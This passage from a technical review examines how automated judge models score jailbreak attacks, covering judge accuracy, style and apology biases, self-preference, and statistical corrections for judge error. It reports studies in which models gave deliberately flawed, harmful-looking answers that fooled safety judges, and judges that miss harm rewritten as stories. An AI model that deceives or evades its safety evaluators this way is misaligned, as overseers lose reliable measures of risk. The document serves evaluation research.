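| Gao | The judge's own validation set | 90 |
| Luo and Han, with defences | Half flagged by most judges, half not | 90 |
| Luo and Han, without defences | The same, but including four doubtful experiments | 82 |
| Schwinn and colleagues, direct prompting | All flagged by StrongREJECT, half harmful | 45 for one target, 58 for another |

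Selection may not be the only cause. The studies used different targets and attacks, and their labellers may have distinguished partial help from refusal differently. To separate these causes, researchers would need to label a random sample of the replies that StrongREJECT didn't flag in the lowest-scoring study.

A judge can look very accurate on a random sample of replies. In *DoubtProbe* (2026), a paper about a defence, three experts labelled 50 randomly chosen replies for each type of attack, and GPT-4o agreed with their majority on 98.3 per cent. This figure measures agreement on typical replies in that paper's tests, including the easy ones. The precision of the reported successes could be much lower if successes were rare. GPT-4o was also the best of several candidate judges on the same labels, so some of its lead may be luck.

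### How much the judge changes the result

A bank that buys a safety test sees the attack success rate, not the judge's accuracy. Gao's figures make it possible to calculate what rate each judge would report for the same 596 replies:

| Judge | Precision (%) | Sensitivity (%) | Accuracy (%) | Reported ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | – | – | – | 45 |
| HarmBench | 83.5 | 97.4 | 90.1 | 53 |
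| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0 | 64.8 | 77.2 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0 | 17.4 | 62.1 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9 | 5.9 | 57.1 | 3 |

The three judges below HarmBench's are small general models given grading instructions. The two Qwen models had high precision only because they rarely flagged anything. A judge that always answered "no" would have had an accuracy of 55 per cent, nearly as good as Qwen2.5-3B's. Gao didn't adjust the instructions for each model, so better wording might help. The results also don't extend to large general models, since GPT-4 did almost as well as HarmBench's judge in Luo and Han's test without defences. But they show that a researcher can't switch to a small model to save money and assume the scores will stay the same.

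Erez and colleagues studied how changing the judge in Garak affects its scores. They ran 25 categories of attack on Mistral Small, Command A and GPT-5-mini, which produced about 23,000 replies. They scored each reply twice, once with Garak's default judge and once with Grok 4.1, using general grading instructions. The two judges' scores differed on more than 5 per cent of replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of replies in six. In the "misleading" category, they differed on 97 per cent.

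To decide which judge was right, Erez and colleagues had a third model, GPT-5.2, label the replies in the 22 categories. Garak's default judges agreed with GPT-5.2 on 72 per cent of replies, and Grok 4.1 agreed with it on 89 per cent. Because these figures measure agreement with another model, the researchers also compared GPT-5.2's labels with the first author's on 200 replies. The two agreed on 93 per cent, with a kappa of 0.85.

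If GPT-5.2 was wrong on 7 per cent of all replies, Grok's true accuracy could be from 82 to 96 per cent and the default judges' from 65 to 79 per cent. These ranges don't overlap, so Grok was probably more accurate overall even though the reference labels were imperfect.

Keyword rules still did better in four categories, sometimes by a wide margin. In "leak replay", the default judge was right on 88 per cent of replies and Grok on 79 per cent. A rule is likely to do well when success means particular text appears in the reply. But in "malware generation", where the judge has to recognise what a piece of code is for, the default judge was right on only 21 per cent and Grok on 95 per cent. Overall agreement with GPT-5.2 was highest, at 89.9 per cent, when Erez and colleagues replaced 17 of the default judges and kept the rest.

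In the "topic" category, the default judge and three general models each agreed with GPT-5.2 on at most 63 per cent of replies. Erez and colleagues suggest that such low agreement may mean the definition of success is unclear. A better judge model wouldn't solve that problem, so the testers would have to rewrite the definition or drop the category.

### Seven judges on Chinese replies

Yang and colleagues built C-SafeQA, a benchmark of harmful requests in Chinese. They wrote 538 plain requests and used 21 techniques, such as role-play and text encoding, to turn them into 8,877 disguised ones. Four large openly available models answered every request. On the replies to the disguised requests, the judges' results were as follows, in per cent, with the last column calculated from the others:

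| Judge | Sensitivity | Harmless replies wrongly flagged | Accuracy | Reported share of unsafe replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference labels | – | – | – | 20 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 43.1 | 8.1 | 82.1 | 15 |
| MD-Judge | 46.8 | 7.7 | 83.1 | 16 |
| NeMo Guard | 25.7 | 5.7 | 80.7 | 10 |
| PolyGuard | 43.5 | 68.9 | 33.6 | 64 |
| Qwen3Guard, doubtful counted as safe | 45.4 | 6.8 | 83.6 | 15 |
| Qwen3Guard, doubtful counted as unsafe | 60.2 | 14.9 | 80.1 | 24 |
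| WildGuard | 23.1 | 3.1 | 82.1 | 7 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 63.5 | 12.4 | 82.7 | 23 |

Six of the seven judges have accuracies above 80 per cent, but the share of unsafe replies they would report ranges from 7 to 24 per cent. Qwen3Guard has a third label for doubtful cases, and its reported share is 15 or 24 per cent depending on how the tester counts them. YuFeng-XGuard misses more than a third of the unsafe replies, but its reported share is close to the reference figure of 20 per cent because its false alarms offset the misses.

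Yang and colleagues found that judges disagreed with the reference labels more often on the disguised requests than on the plain ones, but this alone doesn't show that the disguises confused the judges. About 2 per cent of the replies to plain requests were unsafe, compared with 20 per cent of the replies to disguised ones, so a judge that always answered "safe" would have disagreed with the labels on 2 per cent of the plain requests and 20 per cent of the disguised ones.

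The results for individual techniques are stronger evidence. In one technique, the target must extract a harmful phrase from the first characters of separate pieces of text. About 91 per cent of the replies were unsafe, but the seven judges caught only 1 to 26 per cent of them. A tester who used any of these judges would rate one of the most successful attacks in the benchmark as fairly weak. The judges did better on most role-play attacks, though PolyGuard flagged nearly every harmless reply to three of them.

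The reference labels also have limits. Three large models first labelled every reply, and a fourth reviewed those they disagreed on. Experts then checked 20 per cent of the unanimous labels and 40 to 80 per cent of the disputed ones. If a judge makes the same mistake as the large models, its verdict will count as correct unless an expert checked that label.

The labels also follow one internal policy, so a judge trained on different rules could reasonably label the same response differently. For example, a target model accurately translated a French sentence that praised smoking and dismissed its dangers. Yang and colleagues labelled the translation unsafe because it repeated the message without a warning. YuFeng-XGuard labelled it safe, which counts as an error here but might be the right label for a translation service.

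### Missed harm by subject

The share of successful attacks that a judge misses can also vary with the subject of the request. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared the combined verdict of three automated evaluators with human labels on 600 jailbreak attempts and found 89.0 per cent agreement. But the evaluators missed 33 per cent of the successful attacks in biology, compared with 11.4 per cent in cybersecurity. If attacks succeeded 30 per cent of the time in both subjects and there were no false alarms, the reported rates would be about 20 per cent for biology and 27 per cent for cybersecurity, so the model would wrongly appear safer in biology.

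The people who labelled these replies were experienced in red-teaming but weren't experts in the subjects. They looked for answers specific enough for an expert to assess, not for advice that would work. They also re-examined every case where the evaluators and the first human label disagreed, without seeing the earlier verdicts. This can correct human errors that the evaluators didn't share, but it can't catch a harmful answer that both missed.

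## Known biases of automated judges

A judge's error rate can depend on features of a reply that are unrelated to how harmful it is, such as its tone, its length or the model that wrote it. An attack or defence that produces many replies with such a feature then scores too high or too low.

Most of the evidence comes from two kinds of task, which Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026) call point-wise and pair-wise evaluation in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*. The judge assesses one reply by itself in point-wise evaluation and compares two in pair-wise evaluation. Attack success rates (ASRs) normally come from point-wise verdicts, while tests of answer quality such as AlpacaEval compare pairs. A bias found in one task may be weaker or absent in the other.

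### Style and tone

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested whether restyling a reply changes a judge's point-wise verdict. A language model rewrote each of 100 human-labelled replies from JailbreakBench, half of them harmful, as a bulleted list, a formal news item and a story. People then labelled the rewritten replies without seeing the original labels. The new labels matched the originals for at least 99 per cent of the rewritten replies, so a human reader could still see the harm.

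Four judges then scored each version. The results for the stories, in per cent, were as follows, with the reported ASRs calculated from the judges' error rates:

| Judge | Harm missed, original | Harm missed, story | Reported ASR, original | Reported ASR, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12 | 36 | 55 | 39 |
| ShieldGemma | 50 | 70 | 30 | 17 |
| WildGuard | 2 | 12 | 55 | 47 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4 | 2 | 54 | 58 |

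The correct ASR is 50 per cent in every case. HarmBench's judge missed 6 of the 50 harmful replies in their original form and 18 when they were rewritten as stories, an increase too large to be luck. WildGuard missed only five more as stories, and Llama Guard 3 missed no more than before. The news style doubled the number HarmBench's judge missed, to 12, but hardly affected the other three judges. With bulleted lists, all four judges classified one or two more replies correctly.

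One likely explanation is that harmful answers in the judges' training data mostly looked like instructions, so a harmful answer written as a story resembles harmless fiction. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in safety evaluation, warns that a model may format its refusals differently from its other answers. A judge could then learn to recognise the format instead of the refusal.

Apologies are the clearest example of such a cue, because models often apologise when they refuse. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked 11 judge models which of two replies was safer, or whether they were equally safe. In one test, the two replies were identical except that one began with an apology, so any harmful content was the same in both and the correct answer was always a tie.

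In a second, more realistic test, the pairs came from two different models. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant added the apology to all of one model's replies and measured how much its win rate changed. For six of the judges, the results in percentage points were:

| Judge | Net preference for the apology, identical replies | Change in win rate, different replies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | 15 |
| GPT-4o | 83 | 13 |
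| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 | 10 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48 | 12 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | 1 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 |

The paper's headline figure, a shift of up to 98 per cent, comes from the identical pairs, where the apology is the only difference between the replies. When the replies also differ in content, the effect is at most 15 points, which is still enough to reverse a close comparison between two models. The bias also varies between judges. Command R Plus was almost unaffected, and Command R preferred replies without the apology.

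Other additions had less effect in the realistic test. A false citation lowered a model's win rate by up to 8 points, and a closing offer of further help changed it by no more than 2.

Checking a judge against human labels may not reveal a bias toward irrelevant features such as apologies. If most of the safe replies in the labelled set begin with an apology, a judge that only checks for apologies will agree with people most of the time. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that judges that agreed with people more often weren't necessarily less sensitive to irrelevant features. They tested judges only on pairs of replies, so their results don't show how often an apology would change the verdict on a single reply.

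### Harmful-sounding answers without substance

A judge can also mistake a useless answer for a dangerous one. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly et al., 2024) introduced the StrongREJECT judge to address this. It scores whether the target refuses and how specific and convincing its reply is, so an answer that merely agrees to help shouldn't get a high score. This matters because some attacks make the target less capable, and it may then try to help but produce nonsense.

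#### Grading what the answer provides

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Real is Your Jailbreak?*, sort replies into five categories:

- **Rejective:** the target refuses.
- **Irrelevant:** the target answers, but about something else.
- **Unhelpful:** the answer is on topic but too vague or fragmentary to use.
- **Incorrect:** the answer is relevant but wrong or unworkable.
- **Successful:** the answer gives detailed guidance that someone could act on.

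Their judge, FJAR, works through these categories in order, comparing the reply with a reference that lists what a real answer would have to cover. They tested it with 200 harmful requests, five attacks and four targets. Five graduate students also labelled the replies, with a majority vote where they disagreed. Averaged over the 20 combinations of attack and target, the ASRs calculated from their results were:

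| Method of judging | Average ASR (%) |
|---|---|
| People | 11.1 |
| Search for refusal phrases | 70.0 |
| Llama Guard | 39.4 |
| GPT-4 with grading instructions | 38.6 |
| HarmBench | 35.9 |
| StrongREJECT | 21.1 |
| FJAR without the reference | 18.5 |
| PAIR's own judge | 14.6 |
| FJAR | 9.7 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 2.0 |

GPT-4 overstated the attack success rate (ASR) by about 27 percentage points, and StrongREJECT overstated it by about 10. The reference halved FJAR's reported rate, but even without the reference, FJAR's rate was far below GPT-4's. FJAR's newer model, GPT-5-mini, and its more detailed categories probably account for much of that difference.

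Part of the gap between human and automated judgements comes from different definitions of success. HarmBench counts a clear attempt to help as a success, whereas Liu and colleagues require a usable answer, so HarmBench's judge could apply its definition correctly and still report a higher rate. FJAR's average could be close to the human figure partly because false alarms and missed successes cancel out. The results table may also contain a copying mistake, because six of the seven other judges have identical ASRs for PAIR on Vicuna and GPT-4o-mini, but leaving out either column would barely change the averages.

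The overstatement varied widely between attacks. With the GPT-4 judge, the ASR on GPT-4o-mini was 45 per cent for TAP, in which a language model writes and revises the prompts, and 43 per cent for CodeChameleon, which hides the request in a coding task. With human judges, the figures were 15.5 and 5 per cent. A tester who relied on the GPT-4 judge would have missed that TAP was about three times as successful.

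#### Removing irrelevant text before judging

*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of this problem to irrelevant material that attacks add to replies, such as role-play or code. Its system divides the reply into short pieces and extracts those that bear on the original request. It then checks whether the extract is relevant and concise, revises it if necessary, and judges only the final version. The verdict is yes or no, and an attack succeeds only if the answer is complete and matches the attacker's intent.

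JailMeter agreed with the human labels on 97.3 per cent of the 330 replies from GPT-4o-mini that remained after obvious refusals were removed. Always answering "failed" would have scored 77.9 per cent, because only 73 of the replies were successful attacks. Without the extraction, JailMeter's final judging step scored 87.9 per cent. JailMeter also ran on GPT-4o-mini, so this test doesn't show how well it judges replies from other models.

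In the same test, StrongREJECT detected only 26 per cent of the successes, so it understated the ASR, whereas Liu and colleagues found that it overstated it. The two studies used different replies and definitions, and possibly different models and thresholds for StrongREJECT. A tester therefore can't assume that a judge errs in the same direction in every test, or correct its scores by subtracting the error measured in another study.

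FJAR and JailMeter could also understate some risks because they require a usable or complete answer, and an attacker may be able to fill in what is missing. Reporting FJAR's five categories separately would at least reveal how many replies were close to success, which JailMeter's yes-or-no verdict can't show.

#### Deliberately useless answers

A target may also give a useless answer on purpose. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) instructed more than 80 models to answer harmful requests with text that looked dangerous but contained deliberate flaws. They removed refusals and had eight judges score the remaining answers from 0 to 1. A judge that recognised the flaws would have given scores near 0.

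Gemini 2.5 Pro's fake answers scored 0.99 with HarmBench's judge and 0.98 with StrongREJECT, which ran on GPT-5-mini. The lowest score from any of the eight judges was 0.77. More capable models generally produced more convincing fakes. A judge may lack the expertise to find the error in a chemical procedure, for example, and non-experts would have the same difficulty.

These scores show that fakes can deceive judges, but they don't measure how often targets produce fakes without being told to. In a separate test, Panfilov and colleagues gave models an explicit choice between refusing, complying and faking. GPT-5 almost never chose to fake, while Qwen3-32B did so in about 19 per cent of cases when it reasoned before answering and 5 per cent when it didn't. The effect on an ordinary ASR therefore depends on the target, and models might fake more or less often when they aren't offered the choice.

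Some of the fake answers may also have been harmful. Panfilov and colleagues checked them with probes trained to detect dishonesty. In three large models, the probes flagged at least 99.6 per cent of the fake answers and fewer than 5 per cent of answers to ordinary requests. But a probe detects an intention to deceive, and a deliberately flawed answer could still contain useful details, so the judges may have been right about some of these answers.

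FJAR's comparison with a reference might catch such fakes if the reference is accurate. JailMeter would probably miss more of them, because its definition of success requires a complete and relevant answer but doesn't mention correctness.

### Replies from the judge's own model or family

Researchers have studied self-preference mostly in general quality ratings. *Play Favorites* (2025) estimates that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers higher scores than the quality justified, and that GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families. Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers.

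Wataoka and Takahashi (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, suggest that familiarity causes self-preference. They found that models gave higher ratings than people did to text the models found probable. This happened whether or not the judge had written the text, so a judge might favour a related model because the two write alike.

A judge may also rate its own answers highly because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out that comparing a judge's scores for its own answers with its scores for other models' answers can't separate bias from quality, so it compares the scores with independent judgements of each answer. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with objectively correct answers and found that much of strong models' self-preference was justified. Harmful self-preference, where a judge prefers its own wrong answer, persisted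 mainly on questions that the judge answered badly.

This evidence doesn't show how a preference for familiar text affects a judge's verdicts on whether an attack succeeded. The judge might rate such text as safer and miss harm, or rate it as a better answer to the harmful request and count more attacks as successful.

#### Evidence from safety scoring

Direct evidence that models judge their own replies too leniently is scarce. In *RADAR*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had four models judge their own replies to attacks, using a set of 800 difficult cases with human labels. Each model's rate of missed harm was at least 11.4 per cent higher than RADAR's, a system in which four models debate the verdict. Chen and colleagues interpret this as self-evaluation bias. But RADAR was more accurate overall than any single judge, so the models might have missed just as much harm in other models'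 replies.

A better comparison is between each model and other single judges on the same replies. The study reports these accuracies, in per cent:

| Judge | GPT-5's replies | Grok-3's replies | Llama 3.1 8B's replies | DeepSeek-R1's replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.0 | 89.0 | 94.5 | 89.5 |
| Grok-3 | 82.0 | 84.5 | 94.5 | 75.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.5 | 87.0 | 96.5 | 89.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81.0 | 89.5 | 97.5 | 86.5 |

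GPT-5 and Grok-3 were the least accurate of the four judges when rating their own replies, which fits the theory that judges overlook harm in what they wrote themselves. But Grok-3 was even less accurate on DeepSeek-R1's replies, so it may be a weaker judge overall. Llama rated its own replies more accurately than two of the other three judges did, and DeepSeek-R1 rated its own more accurately than one of the others did. These figures also combine missed harm with false alarms, and only missed harm would support the theory. At most, they suggest a bias in GPT-5.

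*MHSafeEval* (2026), a study of mental-health counselling by language models, found no sign of self-preference when it checked its harm labels. The two judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, agreed on 60.3 per cent of replies from GPT-3.5 and 61.9 per cent of those from Gemini 2.5. This is weak evidence, because the two rates would be similar if each judge were equally lenient towards its own family. However, that leniency should make the judges disagree more about GPT and Gemini replies than about other models' replies, and they disagreed less. The counselling conversations weren't jailbreak tests, so self-preference in attack scoring remains an open question.

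### Order and length

A judge can favour the first or second reply only when it sees more than one. In the realistic comparisons by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, the largest change in win rate from swapping the order was 29 points, for Claude 3 Haiku, which favoured the second reply. Llama 3 70B favoured the first by 18 points, and Mistral 8x7B was almost unaffected. When the researchers tested for other biases, they presented each pair in both orders so that order wouldn't distort the results.

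This bias could affect a paired test if the judge sees the unfiltered and filtered replies together when scoring them, or if the tester uses pairwise comparisons to measure how much a defence worsens ordinary answers. It can't affect a judge that reads one reply and decides whether an attack succeeded.

A reply's length could affect a judge's verdict whether the judge rates one reply or compares two. *EvalSafetyGap* reports that judges rating general quality have historically preferred longer answers regardless of quality. To test safety judgements, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had a model rephrase replies at greater length without changing their meaning. This changed win rates by less than 2.5 points in realistic comparisons. When comparing two versions of the same reply, several judges preferred the shorter one, GPT-4 Turbo by 25 points.

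The researchers suggest that earlier studies found a larger preference for length because the longer answers in those studies could also contain more information. A longer reply to an attack may also contain more harmful detail, and a higher harm score would then be correct. The researchers' test covers only comparisons, so it doesn't rule out an effect of length on single verdicts.

Text in a reply can also influence the judge. In the worst case Eiras and colleagues measured, one judge missed every harmful reply.

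### Biases in a paired test

In a paired test, one judge scores both the attack and the defence. A defence can change the style of the replies, so the judge's error rates can differ between a defended and an undefended chatbot, just as they can between two targets.

Suppose attackers try to get the bank's chatbot to write scam messages. No planted secret can settle whether a message would deceive someone, so the testers use a judge. Without a defence, 100 attacks produce 40 usable scams. Defence A blocks 20 of them and leaves the other 20 unchanged. Defence B rewrites every reply as a gentle story, which spoils 10 scams but leaves 30 usable. The judge never flags a harmless reply, but it detects 90 per cent of scams in the chatbot's usual style and only 50 per cent of those in stories. These invented figures give the following result:

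| | No defence | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable scams in 100 attacks | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| Share that the judge detects | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Successes the judge reports | 36 | 18 | 15 |
| Reported fall in ASR | – | 50% | 58% |
| True fall in ASR | – | 50% | 25% |

The judge ranks Defence B first, although Defence B lets through 50% more scams than Defence A. The judge misses the same share of scams with and without Defence A, so its misses don't affect the relative fall it measures. It misses a larger share when Defence B is in place, because Defence B disguises some scams without preventing them, and the judge counts those as prevented.

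With these numbers of scams, the ranking reverses if the judge's detection rate for Defence B is less than two-thirds of its rate for Defence A. Eiras and colleagues' results make this plausible. When they turned replies into stories, ShieldGemma's detection rate fell from 50 to 30 per cent, a ratio of 0.60, which is low enough to reverse the ranking. The rate for HarmBench's judge fell from 88 to 64 per cent, a ratio of 0.73, so it would still narrowly rank Defence A first. Llama Guard 3 would rank the two correctly by a wide margin. These calculations leave out false alarms, which could also differ between the defences.

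A judge can also underrate a defence. In another experiment, Panfilov and colleagues instructed Qwen3-32B to give fake answers to harmful requests and attacked it with a version of GCG. HarmBench's judge scored the answers as harmful, but a probe classified 96 per cent of them as fake. Going by the reported ASR, the instruction would appear to have failed, even though an attacker might have got little of use. The researchers advise against using such an instruction as a defence, because the dishonesty could spread to other tasks.

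ACEA scores the target's reply before and after filtering, and errors in the two scores have different consequences. If the target tends to answer in stories, the judge may miss harm in the unfiltered reply and underestimate the attack's potency. ACEA would then record too few dangerous attacks for the defence to stop. If the tone changes only during filtering, the potency score may be accurate but the filtered score too low, which makes the defence look better than it is.

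Self-preference could also affect the two scores unequally. If the judge and the chatbot use the same model but a different model rewrites the reply, only the unfiltered version is in the judge's own style. *EvalSafetyGap* warns of a conflict of interest when a model judges safety-filtered versions of itself. The evidence on self-preference in safety scoring is mixed, so a tester can't predict whether it would help or hurt the defence's score.

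If the judge gives high scores to confident but empty answers, an attacker that learns from those scores will tend to repeat the messages that produce such answers. The reported ASR could then rise from round to round without the chatbot revealing anything more useful.

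## Correcting scores for judge error

A tester who knows how often a judge makes each kind of mistake can estimate the true attack success rate (ASR) from the reported one. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judge models.

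### The standard correction

A judge reports a success either because it detects a real one or because it raises a false alarm. The expected reported rate is therefore:

Observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

True rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the bank's judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85, and reports success on 30 per cent of attempts. The corrected ASR is 0.15 ÷ 0.75, or 0.20. In 100 attempts with 20 real successes, the judge detects 18 of them and raises 12 false alarms among the 80 failures, for a total of 30 reported successes.

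This judge's false alarms and misses cancel out when the true ASR is 60 per cent. It overstates the ASR below that rate and understates it above. It also shrinks the differences between attacks and between defences, so a true difference of 20 percentage points appears as 15.

Statisticians call the denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that the correction requires *J* to be above zero. The correction also becomes very unstable when *J* is small. On Gao's 596 replies, the small judge Qwen2.5-3B had a *J* of about 0.05, so an error of 1 point in its reported rate would change the corrected rate by about 19 points.

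The formula can also give impossible answers. With a specificity of 0.85, a judge should flag about 15 per cent of replies even if every attack fails. If it flags only 10 per cent, the corrected ASR is −7 per cent. This may be chance, or the tester may have measured the specificity on replies that were harder to judge than these.

### Error rates that differ between defences

Suppose the bank tests another defence and the judge again marks 30 per cent of attacks as successful. This defence changes the style of the replies, so the judge raises fewer false alarms and its specificity is 0.95. The corrected ASR is now 0.25 ÷ 0.85, or 0.29. The new defence lets through nearly 50 per cent more attacks than the old one, but a tester who used a specificity of 0.85 for both would conclude that they were equally good.

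Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly a comparison can go wrong when a tester shares error rates in this way. The test used MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with known answers, so Fiedler could compare each estimate with the truth. In biology, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates were:

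| Method | Gemma's estimated lead (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Standard correction, one set of error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Standard correction, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |

The judge's *J* was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Using the same error rates for both models made a wrong result much worse, and the narrow interval would have made it look trustworthy. Using separate rates avoided the false conclusion but gave an interval too wide to be useful.

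In mathematics, the two models were almost tied, and the data showed no clear difference in *J*. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. A tester therefore can't justify sharing error rates just by failing to find a difference between them. The judge in this test graded answers for correctness, not harm, but the same algebra applies.

Blocked messages cause a similar problem in a paired test. Suppose a filter blocks 400 of 1,000 attacks and the attacker receives a fixed refusal each time. The judge, with its original sensitivity of 0.90 and specificity of 0.85, flags 180 of the 600 delivered replies. Correcting the 30 per cent rate among delivered replies gives 20 per cent, or 120 real successes, so the ASR is 12 per cent of all attacks. If the tester corrects the overall rate of 18 per cent, the result is 4 per cent, because the formula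 subtracts false alarms for 400 blocked attacks that couldn't have produced any.

The tester therefore has to estimate the judge's errors for each combination of attack, defence and target, using the replies that the judge actually scores. Three attacks, four defences and two targets make 24 combinations, which would need 4,800 human labels at 200 each. In a small experiment like ACEA's, with 30 rounds for most pairs, people could read every reply instead.

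### Multiplying by precision

Gao and *A Coin Flip for Safety* use a simpler correction that multiplies the reported ASR by the judge's precision. In the bank's original example, 18 of the 30 reported successes are real, so the precision is 0.60 and the corrected ASR is 0.18. This removes the false alarms but leaves out the two successes the judge missed. Dividing 0.18 by the judge's sensitivity of 0.90 adds them back and gives 0.20.

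Gao acknowledges that multiplying by precision doesn't correct for harm the judge misses. This matters little if the judge misses few successes. On Gao's replies, the method lowers the HarmBench judge's rate from 53 to 44 per cent, close to the human figure of 45. But Qwen2.5-7B's rate was only 8 per cent, and nearly all the successes it reported were correct, so its corrected rate is still about 8.

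A tester also can't measure precision on one defence and use it for another, because precision falls when attacks succeed less often. If a better filter reduces the true ASR to 5 per cent, this judge will report about 19 per cent. Multiplying that by the old precision of 0.60 gives 11 per cent, more than twice the true rate.

### Goals with several attempts

Neither correction works unchanged when the ASR is the share of goals with at least one success in *N* attempts. The judge's sensitivity and specificity describe single replies, but a goal counts as a success if the judge flags any of its *N* attempts, so each extra attempt adds another chance of a false positive.

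Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99 for single replies, and its errors are independent. An attack makes ten attempts at each of 100 goals and succeeds exactly once on 20 of them. The probability that the judge raises no false alarm on any of the ten replies for a failed goal is 0.99^10, so its specificity for whole goals is about 0.90. It will report about 26 goals as achieved. Applying the standard correction with the single-reply error rates gives 28 per cent, further from the truth than the uncorrected 26 per cent. Applying it with the error rates for whole goals gives the correct figure, 20 per cent.

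Real errors aren't independent, so a tester can't reliably calculate goal-level error rates from the rates for single replies. People have to read all the attempts for a random sample of goals. Nguyen and colleagues similarly recommend validating the whole procedure for selecting and combining replies. Error rates measured on the sample apply only to the number of attempts per goal in that test, so labels from a test with ten attempts can't correct one with fifty.

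Judge error is also harder to correct when an attack stops at the first flagged reply. If that reply is a false alarm, nobody knows whether a later attempt would have succeeded, and no formula can recover the missing replies. This is one reason to collect several flagged replies per goal, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* advises. On Gemma 3 1B, a single flagged reply from the Best-of-N attack gave very little confidence that the attack had achieved the goal.

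People still have to read the extra flagged replies. Every attack must also be allowed the same total number of attempts, because continuing after a false alarm gives an attack more chances to succeed.

### Combining human labels with judge verdicts

*Prediction-powered inference* uses a small set of human labels to correct a large set of judge verdicts without estimating the judge's sensitivity and specificity. People label a random sample of replies, and the tester measures how much the judge overstates the ASR in that sample. The tester then subtracts this amount from the judge's rate on the remaining replies.

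Suppose a judge scores 2,200 replies and people label a random 200 of them. In the labelled sample, the judge flags 60 replies, 36 of them correctly, and misses 4 successes. The ASR is 20 per cent by the human labels and 30 per cent by the judge's, so the judge overstates it by 10 points. If the judge also flags 30 per cent of the other 2,000 replies, subtracting those 10 points gives a corrected rate of 20 per cent.

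A refined version, called PPI++, adjusts how much weight the judge receives:

Corrected rate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on unlabelled replies − judge's rate on labelled replies)

A sample with unusually many flagged replies probably also has unusually many real successes, and the second term adjusts for this. Setting λ to 0 leaves out the judge's scores, and setting it to 1 gives the simpler method above. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the judge is biased, and that a suitable λ makes it at least as precise as an estimate from the human labels alone.

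Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give formulas for the uncertainty of each method. For the 2,200 replies above, approximate intervals based on these formulas are:

| Method | Estimated ASR (%) | 95% interval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, uncorrected | 30 | 28.0 to 32.0 |
| Standard correction, assuming the judge's error rates are known exactly | 20 | 17.3 to 22.7 |
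| Standard correction, including uncertainty about the error rates | 20 | 13.1 to 26.9 |
| The 200 human labels alone | 20 | 14.5 to 25.5 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 20 | 14.6 to 25.4 |
| PPI++ with the best λ (0.52) | 20 | 15.7 to 24.3 |

The uncorrected interval is the narrowest and doesn't contain the corrected estimate of 20 per cent. More judge verdicts would narrow it further around the wrong value. Including uncertainty about the judge's error rates makes the standard correction's interval about two and a half times as wide as it would be if those rates were known.

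The standard correction is also less precise here than the human labels alone, because it uses the labels only to learn about the judge, even though they also measure the ASR directly. Lee and colleagues calculate that if a judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90, and it can score an unlimited number of replies, the correction is more precise than human labels only for true rates between about 17 and 83 per cent. A strong defence should bring the ASR below that range. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, was accurate enough for the correction to beat human labels alone, though one was on the easier AlpacaEval benchmark.

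#### Which correction to use

Chen and colleagues prove that, with large samples, prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the standard correction. Lee and colleagues prefer the standard correction because, unlike prediction-powered inference, it remains valid if the labelled replies contain a different share of successes from the test replies.

The choice therefore depends on where the labels come from. A tester who wants to reuse an old labelled set needs the standard correction, and has to assume that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new replies. That assumption failed in Fiedler's comparisons. For a paired test, it is safer to label a random sample of each combination's own replies and use PPI++. The PPI++ estimate can still be wrong when the judge is very poor. In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, and the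 interval of 5.9 to 23.7 excluded the true lead of 4.8.

These formulas also assume that replies are independent, but an attacker in a paired test may learn from each round. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, had a similar problem because many of its judge's verdicts concerned the same paper. It recalculated the result 10,000 times, each time drawing whole papers at random and varying the judge's error rates within their uncertainty. A tester could do the same with whole battles instead of papers, if there are enough separate battles.

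### Choosing replies for people to label

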